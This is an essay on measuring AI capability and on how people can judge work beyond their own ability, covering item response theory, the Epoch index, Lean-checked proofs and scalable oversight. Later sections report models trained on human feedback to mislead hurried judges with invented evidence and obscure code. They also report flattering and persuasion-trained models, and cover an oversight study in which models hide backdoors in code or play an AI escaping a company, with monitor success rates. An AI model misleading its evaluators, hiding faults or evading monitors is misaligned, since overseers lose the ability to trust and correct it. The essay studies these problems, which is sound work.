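Most of what people want to know about a machine's intelligence does not come from two-player games. But a question can take the place of an opponent, and solving it then counts as a win. This is the basis of item response theory, which testers use to mark exams. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes it as a family of models linking an unobservable trait to observable performance. The theory assumes that test takers and test items lie on one continuum.

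The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. In his model, the odds that a person solves a question are the person's ability divided by the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the question as the second player. Some chess websites treat puzzles as players in this way, giving each one a rating that rises when someone fails to solve it and falls when someone succeeds. Later versions add a slope for each question, because questions differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones.

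A perfect test score, like an unbroken run of wins, doesn't show how far the test-taker's ability exceeds the difficulty of the questions, however many there are. A question provides the most information about someone who has an even chance of solving it. If the chance is *p*, the information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at one half and about 0.01 at 99%. Measuring a test-taker who gets 99% of the questions right therefore takes about 25 times as many questions as measuring one who gets half of them right equally precisely. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that someone who writes 1,000 questions has to choose between making them all about equally hard, which gives a precise measurement over a narrow range, and spreading them out, which covers a wide range with few questions at each level.

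*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how MMLU, a popular benchmark that tests knowledge of subjects from history to astronomy, no longer clearly separates the leading models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when MMLU came out in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range so narrow that chance could explain the differences, and companies have stopped reporting the scores.

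The ceiling is about 93% because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. In the scores alone, a question with a wrong answer in the key looks like an extremely hard question, because even the best test-takers are marked wrong on it.

Researchers then write harder benchmarks. When Humanity's Last Exam appeared in early 2025, the best score was 13.4%. The best score had risen to 44.7% by April 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 working with tools. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark usually lasts one to three years. Lee says that Humanity's Last Exam is certainly harder than MMLU, but that it is difficult to say how much harder. Comparing scores on the two tests directly doesn't help, because the same score means different things at different levels of difficulty, as scoring 60% does against a child and against a grandmaster.

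### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index solves this with a ladder on which the benchmarks are the steps. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model *m* gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, adjusting all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions were as close as possible to the real scores. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, but the missing scores did not matter much because models tested on several benchmarks connected them, just as intermediate players connect a beginner with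 a champion.

The fit would be equally good if you added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubled them all and halved the slopes. So the researchers set the zero and the unit by assigning WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year.

A gap on this scale is less definite than an Elo gap because its effect on the odds depends on the benchmark. A gap of 400 Elo points means ten wins per loss for any two players. The difference of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 raises the predicted score on WinoGrande from 83% to 93% and multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 3. On a benchmark with a slope of 3 and a difficulty of 2.65, the same difference raises the predicted score from 4% to 50% and multiplies the odds by 23.

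Epoch AI rescales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It says that the numbers mean nothing on their own, but that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The scale has no maximum. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks.

Zvi reported in *AI #195* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November 2026 and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had since matched it. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. Fable 5.2 scored 24 points above GPT-5, which had scored 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI had found that the best score rose 14 points a year after September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for models without that training. Over the 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the rate was about 19 points a year.

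People dispute whether equal steps on the index are equal in any other sense. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index with IQ and argues that its intervals come from the modelling assumptions, in this case the choice of an S-shaped curve. The best evidence that the steps have some stable meaning is METR's time horizons. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon. GPT-6 Astra is 19 points above GPT-5, or almost four doublings. GPT-5's horizon was 2.3 to 3.5 hours, depending on the task set, so Astra's should be about 32 to 49 hours. METR's newer and much longer tasks gave Astra a horizon of about one working week. That is a good match, though the forum post warns that the two measures may share distortions, and both rely on tasks that are easy to mark.

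The assumption of a single line also fails in places, though much more mildly than the assumption that odds multiply failed in Go. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on an image benchmark, while Google's models showed the reverse. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when it came out, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software benchmarks alone.

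Models with few informative scores are also hard to rate. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a similar scale to track how the cost of AI falls, finds that the error of its estimates varies greatly from model to model. It therefore pulls the least certain estimates towards the average for models released in the same month. This is a reasonable guess, and more principled than the chess federation's 800 points, but part of such a model's score then comes from its release date rather than its answers.

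### Where people stand on the index

The official index has no human baseline and no value that corresponds to human-level AI, according to a reply from Epoch in the comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. Fable 5.2's score of 174 therefore measures how far it is above other models. It does not measure the gap between machines and people, just as Stockfish's rating among programs does not measure how much better it is than Carlsen.

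Researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab have tried to add people to the scale. Their first attempt, *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*, placed several levels of human skill on it but had to leave out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, because what was hard for people was easy for the models and vice versa. Most people score nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and little better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of people and models fits both tests.

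The lab's second attempt, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaces the line with four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks), and "legacy QA" (old question-answering tests). It has nine human levels, from the average person up to committees of experts. On scientific knowledge, the best models have passed all nine. On the hardest version of GPQA, for instance, experts score 81% and the best model 95%. The researchers say this reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On agentic capabilities, the best models had reached the level of a skilled generalist by late August 2026.

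Estimates of fluid intelligence show how weakly the data still connect people and machines. Scores fill only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks, so the researchers had to add further assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Of ten runs of the calculation, six put the best models above the average person and four put them below, and both groups fit the scores equally well. The results therefore don't settle which is ahead, let alone by how much. Better human data would help, and collecting it is not expensive compared with training a model. Few people have taken the hard benchmarks under good conditions, and hardly anyone has given the easy ones to experts.

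A high rank on Epoch's index does not guarantee that a model will do well at real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

### Questions nobody has solved

A question that nobody has solved is like an opponent who has never lost: it gives only a lower limit on the gap. If 100 equally strong mathematicians each try it once and all fail, the question is at least about 600 Elo points above them. The results are compatible with any greater difficulty, even infinite difficulty, because the question might have no answer.

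Even the minimum is probably too high. The calculation treats the 100 attempts as independent, but mathematicians learn the same methods from the same books and may all have missed the same trick. In that case, their 100 failures would be little more evidence than one. The same applies to running one model 100 times.

Ho and colleagues had a version of this problem at the hard end of their scale. Most models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, where a large change in difficulty barely changes the predicted score. They think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. Their fitting procedure also penalises extreme values. If every model scored exactly zero, only this penalty would keep the estimated difficulty finite, so the estimate would depend on the penalty rather than on how hard the benchmark is.

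Once a model has solved a question at least once, its success rate gives an estimate of the gap between the two. If it succeeds in 10 of 1,000 independent attempts, the odds are 99 to 1 against it, and the question rates about 800 Elo points above the model. Easier questions connect the model with weaker models, and eventually with questions that some people solve and others don't. In principle, this chain can measure the gap between people and a machine far beyond them, even if no person could solve the questions at the top.

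The Jacobian conjecture has no such chain. Decades of human failures give a minimum for its difficulty, and the counterexample shows that the machine could solve it, but there are no partial successes in between from which to calculate the gap. To get them, somebody would have to give the problem thousands of times to weaker models that had never seen the answer and count how often they succeeded.

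## Judging work one could not have done

Ratings and test scores both depend on someone recognising a win or a right answer. Anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, but a question that nobody has solved has no answer key. The fourth step of the argument is that observers can judge a machine's choices only up to their own ability. If that is true, they cannot mark the answers that would be most informative about a stronger machine.

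### Only a doctor can test a doctor

Socrates argues for a version of this step in Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1927). Critias has proposed that temperance, the Greek virtue of self-control and good sense, is a knowledge of knowledge, by which people can tell what they and others know. Socrates asks whether someone with this gift could tell a real doctor from a pretender. The examiner would have to question the man about health and disease, and consider whether his words were true and his treatment right. That requires knowing medicine, so only another doctor could expose the pretender. Socrates says that other craftsmen, too, can recognise only members of their own craft.

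Socrates said that if people could recognise knowledge in others, they could leave every task to somebody who understood it, and households and cities would run without error.

The argument leaves out what patients can see for themselves. A patient can tell whether his fever has gone, even if he cannot tell whether the prescription follows the principles of medicine. One recovery proves little, because most fevers pass on their own. A high rate of recovery is better evidence, although Socrates could reply that some doctors take only mild cases, and that it takes a doctor to recognise a mild case. A layman can get round this by assigning patients to doctors by lot. With enough patients, each doctor gets about the same mixture of mild and serious cases, so the layman only has to count recoveries.

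### A novice and two experts

The philosopher Goldman (2001) gave the question its modern form in *Experts*. Two people who claim to be experts contradict each other. A novice has no opinions on the subject that he would trust, and he cannot become an expert before he has to decide. Goldman asked whether the novice can still have good reasons to believe one more than the other. He suggested five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of bias, and track records. Some of these are much less useful when the expert is a machine smarter than every human.

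Most of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman called esoteric statements, which a novice cannot assess. But a novice watching two experts debate can see whether they answer each other's objections. If one answers every objection and the other does not, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned against relying on quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Language models give them whether they are right or wrong. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that terrible mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly and emphasising the wrong things, "but AI has broken that signal".

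Goldman treated agreement with some simple mathematics. Suppose a novice is undecided about a claim *H*, and an expert X believes it. The odds on *H* then change by the factor

P(X believes *H*, if *H* is true) / P(X believes *H*, if *H* is false)

If expert X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, X's acceptance of *H* multiplies the odds that *H* is true by 4, raising its probability from 50% to 80%. If a second expert, Y, is equally reliable and makes independent mistakes, Y's acceptance multiplies the odds by 4 again, raising the probability to 94%. But if Y believes whatever X believes, Y will agree with X whether or not *H* is true, so the probability stays at 80%.

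A thousand copies of one model resemble a guru and his followers. If they all give the same answer, it is probably not a random slip, but it may be a shared mistake. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general. Even so, a novice who counts copies needs some reason to think they would have disagreed if the answer were false.

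Credentials depend on examiners who have mastered the subject. No human examiner has mastered what a machine beyond every human can do, and whether other machines can examine it is a separate problem. Evidence of bias is still useful, at least for judging claims by the companies that sell the machines. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice can likewise discount a company's praise of its own machine without understanding the machine. The machine's own biases are harder to discover, because it has no employer or fees that a novice could check.

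Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, and they are also the most reliable evidence for judging work one could not have done. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could not tell whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things in advance must have some way of knowing them that others lack. Luck is an implausible explanation when a question has countless possible answers, such as which series of steps will land a spaceship on the Moon. A novice can use this evidence even when the expert's ability is far beyond his own.

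But track records are often unavailable. Goldman noted that jurors cannot collect them for expert witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and proposes giving up on the problem.

### Islands and credence goods

*Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (Nguyen, 2020) examines when outsiders can use track records to judge experts. Nguyen calls a field obvious if it produces results that outsiders can judge. He can barely understand an aeronautical engineer, but he trusts the profession because planes rarely fall down. He calls a field subtle if outsiders have no such test. His examples include abstract painting and number theory, where he could not tell a good proof from "mechanically generated garbage".

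Outsiders can still have grounds to trust a subtle field if an obvious one depends on it. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and everybody can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it is subtle and unconnected to any obvious field. In such a field, only an expert can recognise an expert, which Socrates thought was true of every field. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands. The philosopher Elijah Millgram suspects that every academic discipline is at least subtle, because a dean who wants to hire a chemist has to ask the chemists.

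Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful on an island, though some philosophers have concluded otherwise. Someone with fairly good moral judgement can recognise a good adviser and learn from him. But advisers cannot help people whose own judgement is bad. A member of the Ku Klux Klan looking for moral guidance will probably choose an adviser who makes him worse. His new beliefs then influence whom he trusts, in what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber, and this can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. The fourth step is close to the truth on an island. If people choose among AI advisers by how wise the advice seems to them, they will get advice that matches their own idea of wisdom.

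Economists have studied a related difficulty in markets. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The operation is worthwhile only if the appendix is diseased, but the patient feels the same afterwards either way. The seller therefore has an opportunity to recommend more than the buyer needs.

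Dental treatment is a credence good, meaning that patients often can't judge whether they needed it even after receiving it. They can tell that a toothache has stopped, but not whether a particular filling was necessary. In a 2020 study, Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich, and 28% of them recommended treatment. The economists could count the bad recommendations because they already knew the state of the patient's teeth. This method works on a machine only for cases whose answers people know, and a machine that handles those well may still be wrong about harder ones.

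### Finding and checking

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. To find two smaller numbers that multiply to 8,051, you can try dividing it by one prime number after another. The first 22 primes fail, and the next, 83, goes in 97 times. But if somebody tells you the answer is 83 and 97, you can check it with one multiplication.

Factoring a number gets harder relative to checking the factors as the number grows. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number with computing that would take one processor core about 2,700 years. Checking the result means multiplying two 125-digit numbers, which takes about 16,000 products of single digits. A computer does that almost instantly. A patient person could do it by hand in a few days, so factoring is a checkable task even for someone who could not have found the factors.

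Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether any round trip through 50 given cities is shorter than 5,000 kilometres. The proof is a route, and you can check it by adding up 50 distances. To find it by trying every route, you might have to try up to about 3 × 10^62 of them.

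Nobody has proved that finding an answer is harder than checking one in this sense. This is the P versus NP problem, where P is the class of questions a computer can answer quickly without help. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. If they were the same and the method were practical, people with ordinary computers could find any answer they can check, and no machine could be far ahead of them on such tasks. One problem of this kind has already turned out to be easier than experts assumed. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), in October OpenAI released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any program can solve that problem. The disproof leaves P versus NP open.

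The definition of NP guarantees a short, checkable proof only when the answer is "yes". If a machine's answer is that no trip is shorter than 5,000 kilometres, there may be no short proof, and the observer may be unable to check the answer. Similarly, proving the Jacobian conjecture true would have taken a long argument, but one formula was enough to show that it was false. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted the formula on social media in July 2026, and other mathematicians could verify it with routine algebra.

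Checking an answer does not show how much intelligence it took to find. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports that the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said an AI's counterexample had not changed his view of what AI can do. He said that there are a great many candidate formulas, and that checking them all is hard for people but not for machines.

### A proof that nobody had read

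Until recently, most mathematical proofs were not checkable in this sense, because only experts could read them, and sometimes even experts could not check them. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

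Programs that do this are called proof assistants. The most popular is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. A mathematician writes both the statement and the proof in Lean's language. A statement corresponds to a type of object, and a proof corresponds to a program that produces an object of that type. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, you write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*, and their sum as 2(*a* + *b*). A small part of Lean, its kernel, checks that each step follows from a few axioms by fixed rules, which are the same whatever the proof is about.

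The largest test of this method came in November 2026 with the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Bernhard Riemann had found a function whose zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers thin out. He conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, which would mean the primes are spread out as evenly as possible.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work on the proof, which took about six weeks. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also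 admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own account of them might make no sense.

On November 20, he released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code in about 175,000 files instead of an ordinary paper. Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at its top, but not that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, and a hidden assumption could make the proof worthless. Hindustan Times expected outside checks to take weeks, but on November 21 the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct.

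Their statement, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reprinted in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), gives four reasons:

- The version of the hypothesis that Alpöge proved comes from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had already examined it.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
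- Several proof checkers, by different programmers and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, documented further checks. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file exactly.

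Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that having one computer check another's work is not circular, because Claude and Lean are very different programs. Claude works statistically and can be persuasive but wrong, while Lean, a proof checker, follows rules literally. Lean has had bugs, but the same bug is unlikely to appear in checkers that different people wrote separately.

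The proof's length turned out to be a poor measure of its difficulty. Alpöge had claimed that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later called this a joke and said the code contained a lot of unnecessary material. Volunteers could remove only about 8% of the code by deleting unused parts. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two new versions written by Claude, one with about 300,000 lines that is easier to read and one with about 76,000. Sernau said he had expanded all the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified that, and packed it up again. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* says that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished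 checking the short version the next day and found no errors.

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a draft of a competing proof months before Alpöge's announcement. The draft was about 900 pages long and written without AI. At the end of November, mathematicians were still reading through it in the old way, while dozens of people had already confirmed the other proof, which is hundreds of times as long.

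So the fourth step is false as a general claim. Nobody alive could have judged Alpöge's proof by reading it, and even Alpöge could not fully judge it, but people know it is correct. Nguyen's outsider still cannot distinguish good number theory from garbage by looking at it, but he can now run a program that does. So far, though, nobody seems to understand the proof.

Computer checking reduced what people have to judge to a short statement, but that judgement can still go wrong. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, but anyone who relied on the code's certificate when reading the paper was trusting an argument that Lean had not checked.

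The proof is also weak evidence of how large the gap is. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Tao, who had said 35 days earlier that the problem needed something beyond current AI and had suggested "maybe 2050". Tao is among the best living judges of how hard a mathematical problem is. Like other mathematicians, he could confirm that a machine had proved the hypothesis, but he had badly misjudged how close machines were to doing so.

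### When results come later

Work on many tasks can be checked only later, as with weather forecasts, medical treatments and the eclipse. Predicting the shapes of proteins offers some of the best evidence. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have asked teams to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 the typical error of DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 was about 1 ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre, while that of the next best method was 2.8. The judges could compare the predictions with the laboratories' measurements without being able to predict the shapes themselves.

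AlphaFold's errors are measured as distances, which have a ratio scale, so an observer can say they were about a third as large as its nearest rival's. This shows how much better one predictor is than another, but only in one domain and up to a ceiling. Because laboratory measurements also contain small errors, the contest can no longer show an improvement once a program's predictions are as accurate as the measurements.

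Track records can also expose people who have impressive credentials but little ability. Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. On average, they did little better than guessing. A novice could have discovered this by comparing the predictions with what happened, but not by looking at the experts' credentials.

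Comparing advisers by how often they are right takes many cases, though. If one adviser is right 60% of the time and another 70%, an observer needs about 350 questions per adviser to have a good chance of telling them apart. Daily weather forecasts can provide that many. If each piece of advice takes ten years to prove right or wrong, the observer has to collect hundreds at once and wait ten years, by which time people will probably have replaced the machine.

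### When no result will settle it

If a government introduces a carbon tax on a machine's advice, it will see what happens with the tax but not what would have happened without it, and a recession or a war may hide the tax's effect. Advice on long-range strategy, such as a peace treaty or a company's next twenty years, has the same problem. It is a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. A country that stays at peace does not find out whether another treaty would have worked better.

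Observers can make some of this advice testable. They can introduce a policy in randomly chosen towns and compare these with the rest, just as the layman compared the two doctors. They can also ask the machine for predictions they can soon check, such as how much emissions will fall in the first year. But these methods test only the machine's knowledge of consequences. A machine could predict every effect of a tax correctly and still give bad advice about whether the lower emissions are worth the higher prices. To test advice on moral questions, observers would first have to agree on which results are better, which is often what they wanted advice about.

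The evidence on such advice is thin, and most of it concerns what people like. In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a less flattering one. Those who used the flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. This is much like Nguyen's echo chamber, because people's approval leads them to the worse adviser.

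### People as judges

AI developers rely on human approval even where better checks exist. A common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate a model's answers and then adjusts the model to produce answers that would get higher ratings. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this method on work that is hard to judge. Subjects had three to ten minutes to decide whether a computer program, or an answer to a question about a long text, was correct. After the training, the model convinced them more often but was no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted incorrect work rose by 24% for the questions and 18% for the programs.

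The model had learned to pick out or invent evidence for wrong answers. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few tests a hurried judge would think of. The judges were as capable as before, but the training had found their weak points, much as the specialised Go program had found KataGo's. An observer's record on ordinary work therefore does not show how well he will judge work from a machine that has learned to please him.

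OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. The update's training had included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in trials seemed to like it.

Also in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 language models. Training the models to be persuasive increased their effect on people's opinions by up to 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate.

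Judges with more time and skill do better, but they often disagree about work at their own level. For a 2025 test called GDPval, OpenAI asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare AI's work with that of their peers, without knowing which was which. Two graders agreed in 71% of cases. In a 2026 study by METR, maintainers of several software projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the projects' automatic tests, and would have rejected about half of them. They would also have rejected about a third of a set of human-written changes that the projects had in fact accepted. The maintainers saw faults that the tests had missed, but they were limited in how fine a distinction they could draw. An improvement in a machine that is smaller than the judges' disagreements will hardly show in their verdicts.

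Mathematicians faced work above their level in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. One of OpenAI's public models labelled another of the results a serious hallucination. OpenAI later withdrew or corrected several papers. But an unreadable paper can still be correct, so the mathematician's reaction did not show whether the problem had been solved.

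People may also become worse at judging work as they hand more of it to machines. In a 2026 experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, working with Anthropic, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who used the assistant averaged 50% on a test shortly afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check a machine's work.

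## Using other machines as judges

An observer who cannot judge a machine's work could ask another machine to judge it. Developers already use AI models to mark the answers of other models, because people are slow and expensive. If this worked at every level, the fourth step of the argument would fail, since an observer's judgement would no longer be limited by the observer's own ability. But the observer may be unable to check the verdicts of a machine strong enough for the job.

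### Chains of judges

One proposed solution is a chain of judges, in which a person checks a model only slightly more capable than they are, that model checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to the machine in question.

A chain of models, each judged by the one before it, is more vulnerable to error than the ladder of players that connects a beginner's Elo rating with a champion's. Anyone who knows the rules of the game can recognise a win at any level of the ladder, and a small error on one step adds only a small error to the total. In a chain, a model that wrongly passes its check becomes the judge of the next one, so a single failure can make every later verdict unreliable. If each link has a 95% chance of holding and the links fail independently, a ten-link chain has only about a 60% chance of holding.

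Someone has to check a machine judge, and if a stronger judge does it, someone still has to check the stronger one. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that many of the larger models agreed well with people on basic quality and security tasks, but that second-level judges were "largely ineffective".

Mathematicians met a similar regress in the 1930s. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes Alan Turing's response. He added the statement that the system is consistent as a new axiom, which gave a stronger system that could not prove its own consistency either, and then repeated the step. Adding each axiom is mechanical, but there is no mechanical test that always determines which ways of continuing the series are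 valid.

Li and colleagues apply the idea to monitors that check whether an AI system still pursues the goal people gave it. If two situations leave identical records, any monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so adding more such monitors does not help. In their example, an invented reference in a paper's bibliography can look as complete as a real one. Someone who reads only the paper cannot tell them apart, but someone who searches the literature can.

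A chain of judges can end in the same way, with a library search, a laboratory measurement or a proof checker such as Lean. But an observer who has one of these checks can often use it directly and may not need the chain.

### How often a weaker overseer succeeds

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker AI models can oversee stronger ones, using four games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it.

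- **Mafia:** Five villagers try to work out which sixth player is secretly killing them, and vote each day on whom to remove. The villagers are the overseers.
- **Debate:** Two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer picks the answer it thinks is true.
- **Backdoor Code:** The opponent hides a fault in a program, which still passes its usual tests but gives a wrong output on one chosen input. The overseer inspects the code.
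- **Wargames:** The opponent plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the overseer tries to stop it. A third model narrates events and decides whether the AI got out.

Engels and colleagues gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. They compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. So the study's measure of general ability depends on human judges.

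Researchers expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model is able enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line with its general ability, and become flat again once it plays perfectly. They tested this on a simple game in which two players take turns to raise a count by between one and four, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 1 can always go on to say 6, 11, 16 and 21, by answering each of the opponent's moves so that the two add up to five. The results followed the predicted shape, with some exceptions among weaker models. Once a model has found this strategy, more intelligence doesn't help it win, so its results no longer measure its general ability.

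Greater general ability favoured different sides in the four oversight games. In Debate, stronger overseers did better, but stronger debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from general ability than overseers did, but only because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

Engels and colleagues then calculated how likely a chain of overseers is to succeed. Every link must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. The table assumes that the machine at the top is 1,000 general points above the first overseer and that each general point is worth one point in the game. It compares a game that gives the overseer a 700-point advantage against an opponent of equal general ability with a game that gives neither side an advantage.

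| Links in the chain | Game that favours the overseer | Even game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.32% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.28% |
| 5 | 76% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.004% |

In the first game, with two links of 500 points each, the overseer is 200 points ahead on each link and wins it 76% of the time. Adding links helps up to a point, after which each extra link raises the overall chance of failure. In the even game the overseer is always behind, so a chain only gives him more chances to lose.

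Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of success in each of their four games at a gap of 400 general points, using the best number of links for each game.

| Game | Oversight succeeds | An overseer acting at random |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | About 50% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Almost never |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Almost never |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Almost never |

Debate has the highest success rate, but it is barely above 50%. The other three overseers do better than chance but still fail about nine times in ten. All four success rates fall as the gap grows.

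The researchers got these figures by fitting lines to the results of single contests, and did not run the chains. The calculation also assumes that the links succeed or fail independently, but models that share a weakness might all fail in the same place. The opponents had been told to deceive, and most of the hidden faults were obvious to a human programmer, so better games might give better or worse results.

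In principle, an observer could use such a study in reverse and infer the size of a gap from how often the overseer succeeds, but only if he knows when the overseer was right. The researchers knew this in Mafia because they had assigned the roles, and in Backdoor Code because they could run the programs. In Wargames they relied on the narrator, another AI judge.

### What AI judges can tell apart

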